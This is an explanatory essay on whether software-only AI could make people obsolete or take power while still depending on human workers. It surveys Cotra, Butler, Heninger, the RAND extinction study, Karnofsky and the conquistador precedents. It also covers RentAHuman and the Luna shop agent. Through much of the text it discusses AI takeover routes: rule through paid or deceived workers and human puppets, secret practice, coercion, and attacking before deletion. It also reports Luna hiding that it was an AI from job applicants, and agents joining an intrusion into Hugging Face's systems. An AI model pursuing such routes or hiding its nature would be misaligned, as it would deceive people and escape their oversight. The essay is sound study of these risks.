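# Whether AI that is only software could make humans obsolete without controlling physical production

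## What it means for software to make people obsolete

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that runs on physical equipment. The AI systems of 2026 need specialised chips, data centres to house them, and power stations and lines to supply the data centres. Producing this equipment requires chip factories, firms that build the factories' machines, and mines. People make, operate and repair all of this, with a good deal of help from automation. The AI production stack is this whole system, including the workers. Writers have worried since the nineteenth century that machines might push people aside. AI systems complicate this worry because they already outdo people at some very hard intellectual work but cannot look after the equipment they run on.

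A data centre cannot run without an electrical transformer, an assembly of copper coils and steel that changes the voltage between a transmission line and a building. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reported that manufacturers typically build transformers to order, that the wait for one has grown in four years from about six months to more than two years, and that only one mill in the United States makes the electrical steel that large transformers need. Two months before that report, the AI company OpenAI had set roughly 10,000 AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention the episode as an example of many agents sharing one set of equipment. Agents capable enough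 to be given such a problem could presumably work out why a transformer had failed, improve the design, find a supplier and order a replacement. They could not build, deliver or install the replacement, and the chips that depend on it would stay off until somebody did.

### What software can reach

Software-only AI here means AI that can think, communicate and operate computers but has no machinery of its own for making or repairing physical things. It can already write and run programs, move money between accounts, and send instructions to people who may not know or care that a machine wrote them. It can also break into computers. Lo and Zhao report that during a 2026 test of AI capabilities at OpenAI, about 700 agents took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

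Software-only AI can act outside the computer through actuators, which are devices that turn commands into physical action, such as valves, vehicles and robot arms. It can operate any actuator that someone has connected to a network. For example, it can open a sluice gate if the gate has a networked motor. But someone has to install that motor and replace it when it burns out. Software can therefore break things much more easily than it can repair them. A few bad commands can wreck a machine in minutes, and replacing it may take two years.

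Software-only AI still can't do work that needs a capable body on site, such as digging ore, pouring a foundation or fitting a circuit breaker. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation that the magazine *Asterisk* published in June 2026, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed about how long that will be so. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, pointed to people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and wriggle through crawl spaces to connect it. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, replied more generally that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, though she agreed that the robots are not very useful yet. "Software-only" therefore describes a stage of AI, roughly the present one, and the definition doesn't specify how long that stage lasts.

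### Three meanings of "obsolete"

Suppose software-only AI keeps improving and people say that it has made them obsolete. They could mean three different things.

People are economically unneeded when their work has little market value. This can happen in some trades and not others. AI could make bookkeepers and paralegals unneeded, for example, while firms building data centres bid up electricians' wages. People who are economically unneeded can also keep their say in public affairs, as pensioners who no longer work can still vote.

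People are powerless when they no longer decide what happens. A takeover occurs if AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's wishes, whether or not the people survive. There might still be plenty of work for people afterwards. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee granted that an AI could in theory make all the high-level decisions for a society while people wearing cameras and earpieces did exactly as it told them. Everyone in that society would have a job and the AI would depend on them, but they would have no say in anything. This discussion uses the term "AI-directed human labour" for arrangements in which people do the physical work while AI plans it and instructs them. Lee thought the society he described would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do at a sensible cost, but he hoped that nobody would put up with it.

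Finally, people are replaceable altogether when AI could continue with none of them alive. This condition can be met without the other two. For example, a country's mines, chip plants and repair robots might need no staff but still follow the orders of an elected government. The machines would keep running if the citizens vanished, but as long as the citizens are there, they have power through their government. Their position may still be precarious, because they can no longer bring the country to a halt by refusing to work.

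By these definitions, software-only AI cannot make people entirely replaceable, because it could not keep running without people such as electricians. It might still make a great deal of human work worthless, or take power, even if every electrician kept their job. The fact that AI needs people is therefore a good answer to the fear of replacement, for as long as it stays true. It answers the fear of losing power only if the people a ruler needs will get their way, which was not true of the slaves that plantation owners needed.

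### Cotra's test

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay published on 5 January in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, gives the most precise account of what full replacement would take. Cotra objected that "artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, had become so loose a term that some people thought such AI had already arrived. She wanted a milestone that readers could picture and honestly disagree about.

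Cotra proposed the concept of a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure they need: chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if it could go on multiplying indefinitely after "every human being suddenly dropped dead". "Indefinitely" means until it reaches hard physical limits. Cotra expects this would involve spreading into space, but she lets sceptics about space take the limit to be the Earth's carrying capacity for AI.

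The bar for making people obsolete is very high. A data centre that kept running for a month after the last person died would not meet it, nor would one whose robots could patch the roof and replace failed components but could not get new chips. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their power supply and buildings. To multiply, they could for a while make their code more efficient and run more copies on the same hardware. After that, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power sources. Later still, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and guard against disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra wrote in January that AI systems clearly did not have these abilities.

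Being capable of self-sufficiency would not make an AI self-sufficient, either. Cotra distinguishes what an AI system could do if people installed it throughout the stack from what people have actually installed. For example, an AI might be perfectly able to run a power plant through robots while human crews still do the building and maintenance because nobody has handed the job over. If everyone died overnight, the AI would have the skill but not the robots. It might struggle to build and deploy them before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that it might find some ingenious way out.

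Cotra likes that her milestone depends on deployment. She expects companies to automate their own production as soon as AI can manage it, and she thinks anyone who expects otherwise disagrees with her about something important. But the milestone combines a question about engineering with one about investment, factories and regulation, so two people can agree about how intelligent the machines will be and still give very different dates for it. This is roughly what happened between her and Lee. He had said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he did not expect enough robot bodies for it to use.

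Nobody can run the test, and Cotra expects the answer to be unclear for a time. Robots would be doing most of the work, but a few people would still be doing odd jobs in scattered parts of the stack, and it would be hard to tell whether anything would stop without them.

She considers self-sufficiency most relevant to the fear that AI might kill everyone, because AIs that did so before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But in Planned Obsolescence she calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world before then and keep robust control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. They might even become self-sufficient partly by tricking or coercing people into building what they lacked.

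### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand, tried a version of this thought experiment in 1863. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius" and published in the Christchurch newspaper The Press, described machines, half in jest, as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding much as they breed animals. Butler argued that people were building their own successors as masters of the earth, but he expected people to live fairly well under the machines, as horses and dogs do under people. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they depend on us for their existence as we depend on the lower animals. People would fuel and repair the machines, help build new ones and turn the old ones into spare parts.

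He then asked what would happen to machines if humans died out, a question Cotra would raise again 163 years later. He wrote that if every animal in Great Britain except man died, and all dealings with foreign countries became impossible, the loss of human life would be terrible. If mankind came to an end, the machines would be "as badly off or even worse".

The weakest step in the letter is the inference that machines will treat us kindly because they depend on us. Farmers depend on sheep and still slaughter them, as Butler knew from farming sheep himself, and he got around this by saying that machines cannot eat us. (Lo and Zhao open their paper with his sentence and test it with a mathematical model, which supports it only under certain conditions.) He was also inconsistent about how long the dependence would last. He wrote that the making of new machines would "remain always in our hands",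 but a few lines later he conceded that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since people have every interest in giving them some. He thought that day very remote.

Butler thought machines could gain supremacy before that day. He wrote that more people were becoming slaves to tending machines all the time, and he ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed. If readers objected that this was impossible, he argued, that proved their servitude had already begun. The people he describes are powerless although no machine can make even a bolt without their help.

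Butler rewrote the letter in 1865 and developed it further in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its chapters called "The Book of the Machines" are presented as extracts from a treatise that persuaded the people of an imaginary country to get rid of most of their machinery. The treatise's author answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. He points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He argues that people are part of the machines' reproductive system just as the bee is part of the clover's. He also warns that a servant can turn into a master by steps too small to notice.

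In 1863 Butler treated machines' need for human help mainly as a source of human power over them. His later comparison with clover suggests that this need not slow the machines at all, because they multiply as fast as people find it worthwhile to build them. The transformer shortage is a fair modern example, because people are ordering the data centres that contribute to it. According to Tuddenham, data centres alone could account for as much as two-thirds of the shortfall in American grid equipment that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect.

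Butler's few pages contain early versions of the four positions that people now take on AI. The first, put forward by the research group AI Impacts, is that AI's dependence on people protects them, because an AI that killed those who run the grid and make the chips would probably be killing itself. The second is that AI can rule through people, who can do whatever software cannot. Cotra grants this possibility, and it fits Holden Karnofsky's argument on his blog Cold Takes that AI could defeat all of humanity combined. The third is Cotra's view that the dependence will end within years, because companies will automate the stack about as soon as AI can run it. The fourth is Lee's reply to her that it will last for decades, because machines that work in the physical world take far longer than software to perfect, mass-produce and maintain.

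## The case that dependence on people protects them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known and very pessimistic writer on AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. In spring 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, took that scenario literally and considered what would happen to the AI afterwards. His article *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* uses "TAI" for "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. It argues that the AI would probably not survive either, because nobody would be left to run the power plants or make the chips it needs.

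The argument has four steps, and each takes something for granted.

1. An AI that pursues a goal over a long time has to keep running. This assumes that the AI has long-term goals, and that it can't arrange for something else to pursue them after it has stopped.
2. To keep running, it needs people. This assumes that neither robots nor stockpiles of spare parts could take the place of workers for long enough.
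3. If it killed people, or disabled enough of them to stop the work, it would defeat its own goal. This assumes that the AI could not recover from the breakdown, and that it could not get by with a small number of survivors.
4. An AI that understands all this will leave people alive. This assumes that it judges its own abilities correctly, and that the people it spares are not a bigger threat to it than a failing power grid.

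Butler hoped that machines would treat people well because they needed them, but Heninger relies only on the AI's self-interest and does not require it to be kind. His conclusion is also limited in time. AI Impacts (2023) summarized it in its April to June newsletter, writing that AI systems are "currently too reliant on human-supported infrastructure" to cause extinction easily without putting themselves at risk. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical paper about the ways humanity might escape destruction by AI, reduces the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Heninger can accept that AI will become extremely powerful, at least in its ability to think, and still hold that it has an excellent reason to wait.

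### Heninger's replies to four objections

Heninger concedes that an AI clever enough to kill everyone might also be clever enough to run a power station, but he doubts that it could be sure of this beforehand. Much of what chip engineers know is tacit knowledge, which they have never written down and which they pass on by working alongside newcomers. Other organisations have found this expertise difficult to copy. An AI that had read every manual could not tell how much the manuals left out until it tried the work. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Robots with perfect hands would make this much less risky, but some risk would remain because, as Heninger points out, most people have fully capable hands and still find it hard to learn a trade.

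The AI could therefore practise first. Heninger agrees, but replies that people could detect this much more easily than a lie. An AI can deceive people about its aims using only its own computations and the text it produces, and researchers have no reliable way to tell a sincere answer from a false one. Making semiconductors, by contrast, takes a factory, specialised machines that only a few firms sell, and a lot of electricity. An AI that maintained its own grid would have to send something out to the substations. Heninger adds that people might ask an AI to show that it could reproduce itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. He thinks this request would be obviously dangerous.

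This is the most useful idea in the essay, but I don't expect detection to achieve everything Heninger wants it to.

 

People can notice something without objecting to it. If a utility announced that robots had taken over its line repairs, most readers would consider it good business news. Cotra expects companies to automate the stack for their own reasons, and in that case an AI that wanted practice could get it by doing its assigned job. Heninger's point still implies that an AI would find it very hard to prepare both thoroughly and in secret. People would have the evidence, but it would protect them only if they had some idea of how to respond.

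Heninger allows that the AI could coerce or charm the engineers into keeping everything going until it had learned their jobs, provided it got all the relevant people to cooperate. They are scattered across the world, and he thinks winning them all over would be significantly harder than persuading a small, hand-picked group. He may overrate the difficulty, because most of these people already do their jobs for wages and would not need to know they were serving the AI's plan.

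The remaining objection is that an AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger answers that the usual reason for expecting AI to attack people is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and control. An AI without long-term goals has less reason to protect itself, but it also has less reason to seize anything. Heninger doesn't think this removes the risk, because some people kill others and then themselves, and an AI might do the same. He worries about this less than about an AI killing for power.

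### The RAND study

Two years later, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, found the same dependence while asking a different question. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

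*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to human existence: nuclear war, engineered disease and the deliberate heating of the climate. For each, the researchers considered how an AI might exploit it and what would stand in the way. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but would not rule it out. They judged extreme heating a true extinction threat, and so a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but wrote that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing it about. They concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three cases unless somebody was deliberately seeking it, and that even then the attempt would face significant constraints. The Sociable's *RAND wargames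 to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's findings at length.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four capabilities to wipe out humanity:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing, for long enough to succeed.
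- It would have to carry on without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, improve pandemic monitoring and invest in AI safety research.

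Heninger's essay treats an AI's dependence on people as a reason for it not to start killing them, while the RAND study treats it as something that would stop the AI partway. Killing everyone would take follow-up work, since isolated communities would outlast the first disaster, and by then the people who maintained the AI's equipment would be gone. In the disease scenario, as The Sociable quotes it, the infrastructure AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. This would stop a reckless AI as well as a prudent one, because the power would fail whether or not the AI had foreseen it.

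It also matters when an AI needs its helpers. The RAND researchers accepted that an AI could act on the physical world through either people or capable robots. People might be enough for the early stages, if the AI could deceive or pay them, but it would need robots for the work that remained after the people were dead.

The claim that an AI would need all four capabilities looks too strong, because it may not need to survive without people. The minimum requirements that The Sociable lists for the climate scenario are only the ability to organise manufacturing on a large scale, the ability to conceal it, and the objective of extinction. Dependence on people is a serious obstacle to a plan that needs constant attention, but much less of one to damage that would continue after the machines had stopped.

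The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, criticized the study's method in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its main objection to the scenarios was that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI should confine itself to three methods that people had already thought of. This is a fair criticism of any general conclusion, because three failed plans don't show that a fourth would fail. A reader of the critique replied that the group should then have offered a concrete example of its own, which it had not. The objection is weaker against the requirement that an AI be able to outlast its human maintainers, because an unknown method would also have to meet that requirement unless it worked all at once or without further help.

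### Where the protection runs out

Heninger and the RAND team were both writing about extinction, but an AI that wanted power would not have to kill the people it relied on, an objection the Existential Risk Observatory also made. A defender of the dependence argument can reply with Heninger's point about coercion, that the AI would have to keep a large and widely scattered workforce cooperating, and that these people might take back control for as long as they were alive and doing the work. One participant in the discussion below the Observatory's critique thought that people would probably not regain control once they lost it, and that the AI would be in no hurry to carry out whatever it planned next. On that view, being useful gives people more time but perhaps no chance to take back control.

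An AI that needs people may not need all of them. A commenter on the copy of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* posted to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, imagined an AI that kept a fraction of the present population doing the jobs that computers require. Heninger's supporters could answer that the fraction would be larger than it sounds, because chip engineers need food, housing and doctors, and somebody has to train their successors. But the AI's dependence would still protect only those workers and the people needed to support them.

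The protection ends once AI is self-sufficient, and it could weaken well before then. To survive after killing everyone, an AI would need only enough power, spare equipment and robots to last until it had built a complete chip industry. The same LessWrong reader suggested that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and expand it. A reader on AI Impacts' site granted that an AI would need people for "more than zero days" but complained that the essay didn't help readers estimate how many. The reader wrote that Heninger had missed obvious ways to ease these problems because he had not tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve them.

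The argument also leaves out the risk to the AI of leaving people alone. If survival is worth the same to the AI either way, killing everyone makes sense only if it thinks this would give it a better chance of surviving than leaving them alone. Heninger's essay is almost entirely about the AI's chance of surviving if it kills everyone, which he thinks is low today and hard to raise without attracting notice. Its chance of surviving if it leaves people alone matters just as much, and may not be close to 1. *But why would the AI kill us?*, another forum essay, points out that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another that might threaten the first. The essay also denies that the two outcomes are worth the same, since an AI with no regard for people could use the resources they live on for its own purposes.

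Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in ten. An AI that expects people to leave it running should hold back. If it expects them to delete it on Friday and puts *q* at one in twenty, the same calculation favours an attack, even though the attack would probably fail. A defender could reply that the AI has less desperate options, such as copying itself to other computers or bargaining. The lack of robots that keeps *p* low would also make it hard to kill everybody by Friday. These are good replies, but they concern what an AI can do in a hurry and do not show that an AI that needs people can safely leave them in charge.

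The sensible course for a defender of this argument is to admit that the protection eventually lapses and to treat the argument as a guide to what people should watch. Some writers who take the danger seriously agree that robots would come before an attack. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI without microscopic self-copying machines takes over a country, builds robotic infrastructure there, and only then attacks humanity. Robots would therefore be a warning sign, but in this scenario the AI would already control the country where it was building them, so the people best placed to see the warning could not act on it. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a 2025 working paper, RAND researchers treat the combination of highly mobile, dexterous robots and artificial general intelligence as a possible source of "significant systemic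 vulnerabilities", but they expect the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many settings.

These arguments assume an AI that plans ahead and calculates correctly. Another of Heninger's LessWrong readers was more worried about something like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war. The reader imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor acts out the role of a villain without thinking through the consequences, seizes computers, communications and power, and does severe harm. Later it needs maintenance and tries to contact the right people, but no one is there to answer. Such a system would need less ability than a careful conqueror, so it might come sooner. An AI that did plan ahead could make a similar mistake by overestimating its ability to repair power stations.

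The RAND findings are the better answer here, because a blundering AI would probably lose its electricity before it could kill the survivors. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion added that an AI competent enough to kill everyone in an instant would presumably have secured its independence first. The reader was not certain, because AI systems fail in very inhuman ways. Both answers suggest that accidental extinction is less likely, but they offer little reassurance that an AI won't kill a great many people by mistake and shut itself down in the process.

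People can also use AI to do harm on purpose. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into two broad paths, losing control of extremely powerful AI and using it as a weapon. The dependence argument was made about the first path. In the second, an AI could help somebody make a weapon without having any goals for its own future, and the data centre's future need for electricians would not deter the attacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) drew on meetings about biological, cyber, nuclear and military dangers, where a common theme was that AI risk does not belong to any single "domain or threat actor".

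A defender can still argue that most human attackers want money, territory or victory, and that they too need a working economy to enjoy it. The RAND team's finding that extinction would be very difficult and require deliberate intent applies to people as well as to AI. But the RAND researchers also thought it plausible that a variety of human actors could carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in the future, a passage the Existential Risk Observatory highlighted. Such an attack could be among the worst events in history even if it fell far short of extinction, and AI's need for human maintenance would not deter the attackers.

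## The case that AI can hold power through human workers

An AI that wanted to rule people could order electricians to keep the power on, so it would have no reason to kill them. Presidents, generals and company directors mostly read, talk and sign things, while other people do the physical work. Software is already good at reading and talking, and it can sign things too if a bank or government office accepts the signature. On this view, an AI's lack of hands matters little as long as people obey it.

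Holden Karnofsky argued for a version of this in a 2022 Cold Takes post, "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined". Setting aside why AI systems might turn on people, he assumed that they had, that they worked together, and that each could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Using figures from a report by Cotra, he estimated that whoever trained the first such system could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He compared the copies to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He wrote that he would worry about those people and saw no reason to worry less about AIs without bodies.

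Somebody could still switch the AIs off, so the AIs would want what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run safely. Human allies would rent the servers and buy the land. People would own everything on paper, and the authorities might have trouble seeing anything wrong. If the site later acquired enough weapons and supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. But Karnofsky's headquarters also includes factories that build robots and military equipment, so in his account human helpers mainly help the AIs get started.

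Alexey Turchin makes the bolder claim that an AI could become the world's sole ruler without any robots, simply by enslaving everybody. He mentions this in passing in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay mostly about why an AI would need robots before it could do without people. He does not explain how the AI would enslave everybody.

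In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison (*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*). The comparison is a good reply to the claim that power requires physical action, but it is less helpful for explaining why people would obey an AI. A jailed boss has usually spent years building the organisation outside, and its members know what happens to people who cross him. An AI would have to build an organisation from nothing or take over an existing one.

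Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. That would be a way to stop needing workers. Ruling through workers is harder in one respect, because the AI would need them to keep coming to work. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves some questions unsettled, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

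### How an AI could get people to obey

The simplest way for an AI to get people to work for it is to pay them. Most people already work for organisations whose owners they have never met, and many would notice little difference if their instructions came from software. Karnofsky expects AIs to earn money through trading and research. The Existential Risk Observatory, in its reply to the RAND study of AI and extinction, suggested that an AI might rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire whoever it needed. Either way, the AI would need an account that no bank froze and, for most contracts, a person or company to act as the employer. Workers can turn down a job, and they leave soon after the wages stop. Wages are also worth having only while shops accept money, so an AI that ruled by paying people would have to keep much of the ordinary economy running.

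Persuasion is cheaper but less reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares cite what happened when OpenAI turned off ChatGPT-4o, a model that often flattered its users. Users demanded it back in numbers that surprised some of the company's researchers, although the model had not been trying to recruit anyone. People evidently get attached to chatbots, but complaining about a product shows only mild loyalty and is poor evidence that they would work nights in a substation for an AI.

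The Observatory took a broader version of the argument from the historian Yuval Harari, who has written that people fight and die for illusions and that AI could trap them behind a curtain of new ones. To do this, an AI would have to hold people's attention for years while neighbours, newspapers and perhaps other AI systems contradicted it.

Deception can be much narrower. An electrician replacing a circuit breaker doesn't need a false story about what the computers are doing, because electricians don't usually ask. Karnofsky imagines AIs that seem to be making money for the company that owns their servers while they use those servers as a headquarters. The risk for the AIs is that somebody, perhaps an auditor or an engineer puzzled by the electricity bill, works out what they are doing.

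Turchin thinks an AI that took over a country would have to keep this secret, since nobody would be happy about it, so it would rule through human puppets. The puppet might be a dictator taking secret advice in one country and an elected politician in another. Turchin adds that these differences would make it hard to take over many countries at once.

To threaten people, an AI needs some way to harm them. Software can blackmail someone with a stolen secret or lock them out of an account, but to injure them it would need armed people who already obeyed it or weapons it could operate over a network. Karnofsky thinks AIs may well be operating drones for armies by then. Blackmail also alerts the victim to a crime, which they can report to the police.

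Much of the Observatory's reply to RAND concerns threats. The Observatory objected that people who seize power by force seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and gave the example of the Netherlands in May 1940. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, after which nine million Dutch surrendered because they thought further resistance was pointless. The Observatory concluded that taking control requires far less killing than extinction does, and that an AI in control could cause extinction later by any means it liked.

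The comparison with extinction is sound, and the RAND researchers were not trying to measure anything else. But the 0.01% figure leaves out most of what made the Dutch surrender. German troops had been fighting in the country for four days, and Germany had an army big enough to occupy every town, whereas an AI would first have to find an army.

The Dutch did not obey their German occupiers indefinitely. In September 1944, Dutch railway workers went on strike against the occupation. The Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run military trains and for a time blocked food shipments to the western cities, which later suffered a famine. Software-only AI would have no railwaymen of its own to bring in, but it could still interfere with food shipments.

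Institutions might also give an AI authority willingly. A company could let an AI draw up the staff rota, then hire people, then set the budget, because each step saves money. Nobody has to lie or make threats. If an employee ignores the AI's instructions, the company can discipline them under its ordinary rules, backed by courts and police who may not know about the AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a bad outcome that could follow when institutions transfer important decisions to AI: people gradually lose their influence until they have no realistic way to regain it. They stress that delegation alone doesn't amount to this, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. To refuse, people would have to take back the work they delegated, which presumably gets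 harder as those who used to do it retire.

Delegation and wages look like the most plausible combination, at least at first, because both rely on habits of obedience that people already have. Large-scale threats would come later, since an AI would first have to recruit people to carry them out.

### Conquerors with borrowed armies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo looked for cases in which a tiny group took over a large society, and found three in one generation of Spanish and Portuguese history.

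Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. The Aztec empire he wanted to conquer had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace and governed the capital through him, but in the summer of 1520 the city revolted and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. The Aztecs' resentful neighbours and subjects saved him. When he attacked the capital again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

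Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor, gave orders through him for some months, had him killed, and then ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and raised a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. Afonso de Albuquerque set about seizing the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He too relied on local allies, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

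Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning can sometimes win by taking sides in other people's quarrels. Applied to AI, this means that two groups of people go to war, and one has AI advisers. That group wins, but by the end the advisers are in charge, and obedient humans put down the rebellions of the rest. The AI would need about as large an advantage over its opponents as Cortés had over his, not unlimited powers of persuasion.

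Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. After Matthew Barnett and another reader objected that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success, he restricted his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the restriction after reading three large history books, and in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that further reading had not changed his overall opinion. Afonso is the best counterexample to the disease theory, since neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he sought much less, ports rather than empires, and his 1513 attack on Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, failed.

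The conquistadors ruled mostly through other people, but unlike software, they could also use force themselves. At the decisive moment, Pizarro's own men fired the guns and seized the emperor. The conquistadors could also live on whatever the locals ate. When allies deserted Cortés, he lost soldiers, but he could retreat to a friendly city and try again. If the people who run an AI's power supply desert it, the AI stops working unless it has copies elsewhere.

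In another way an AI's position would be easier than Cortés's, because companies and governments are inviting AI systems to help run their finances, whereas the Aztecs never invited Cortés to run their treasury. Stalin may be a closer parallel. He rose within the Soviet Communist Party over several years by using a post that let him appoint supporters to other posts, while other people ran the railways and factories. But those supporters knew whom they were supporting and expected something in return, which again raises the question of what an AI could offer and whether anyone would believe it.

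### AI systems that hire people

The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents pay people to do things in the physical world. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes advertisements for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton at $100. One agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. If the agent did this unprompted, it is a small but complete example of AI directing human labour.

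On 20 February, the site's homepage claimed 12,049 jobs, but Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every publicly visible listing that day and found 303. Some listings were for hundreds of people each, mostly for social media tasks, and the places on offer added up to exactly 12,049. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job advertisements may also count places rather than listings.

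Of the 303 listings, 99 came through software connections and the rest through the ordinary website. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that a person could be behind any of the 99, and that software controlling a web browser could be behind some of the others. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the job.

One of the two researchers applied for a trivial online task, did it and sent proof. When the two wrote up their results, the application was still pending and no payment had arrived. A reporter also earned nothing, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026). heise online's *Rent a human* noted that people rather than AI agents had written some of the requests, and that others were nonsense, probably meant to feed the excitement about AI agents.

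By the end of May, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) had examined 981 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman. Two rival sites had one listing between them. Of the 981 listings, 779 asked a worker to do something. Labels on the site attributed only 72 of these to an agent or bot, under 20 display names, and nobody had verified the labels. Three-quarters of the 72 involved physical activity, compared with 45% of those labelled as coming from humans. Requesters had cancelled more than half of the 779.

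RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor, mentions an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics companies, but this is the company's own description. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, advises repeating the early RentAHuman measurements on other platforms and at other times before drawing conclusions about how common this is.

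The evidence that people will apply is much better. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 50,953 applications for the 303 listings. Applying takes little effort, and some applicants were no doubt curious or joking, but an AI with money could easily find someone to run an errand. It would not have to reveal that it was an AI, either. The site recorded the poster as human for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that had come through software. Simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings as likely fraud or other abuse, but the site used none.

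In a longer test, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems on real tasks, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock and prices, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering a job after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. According to Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*, the San Francisco shop opened on 1 April and Luna hired three people. Fortune (2026) reports that another Andon Labs agent hired a barista for a café in the same way.

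Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the job advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". An AI with no hostile aims could conceal what it is in this way simply to fill a vacancy.

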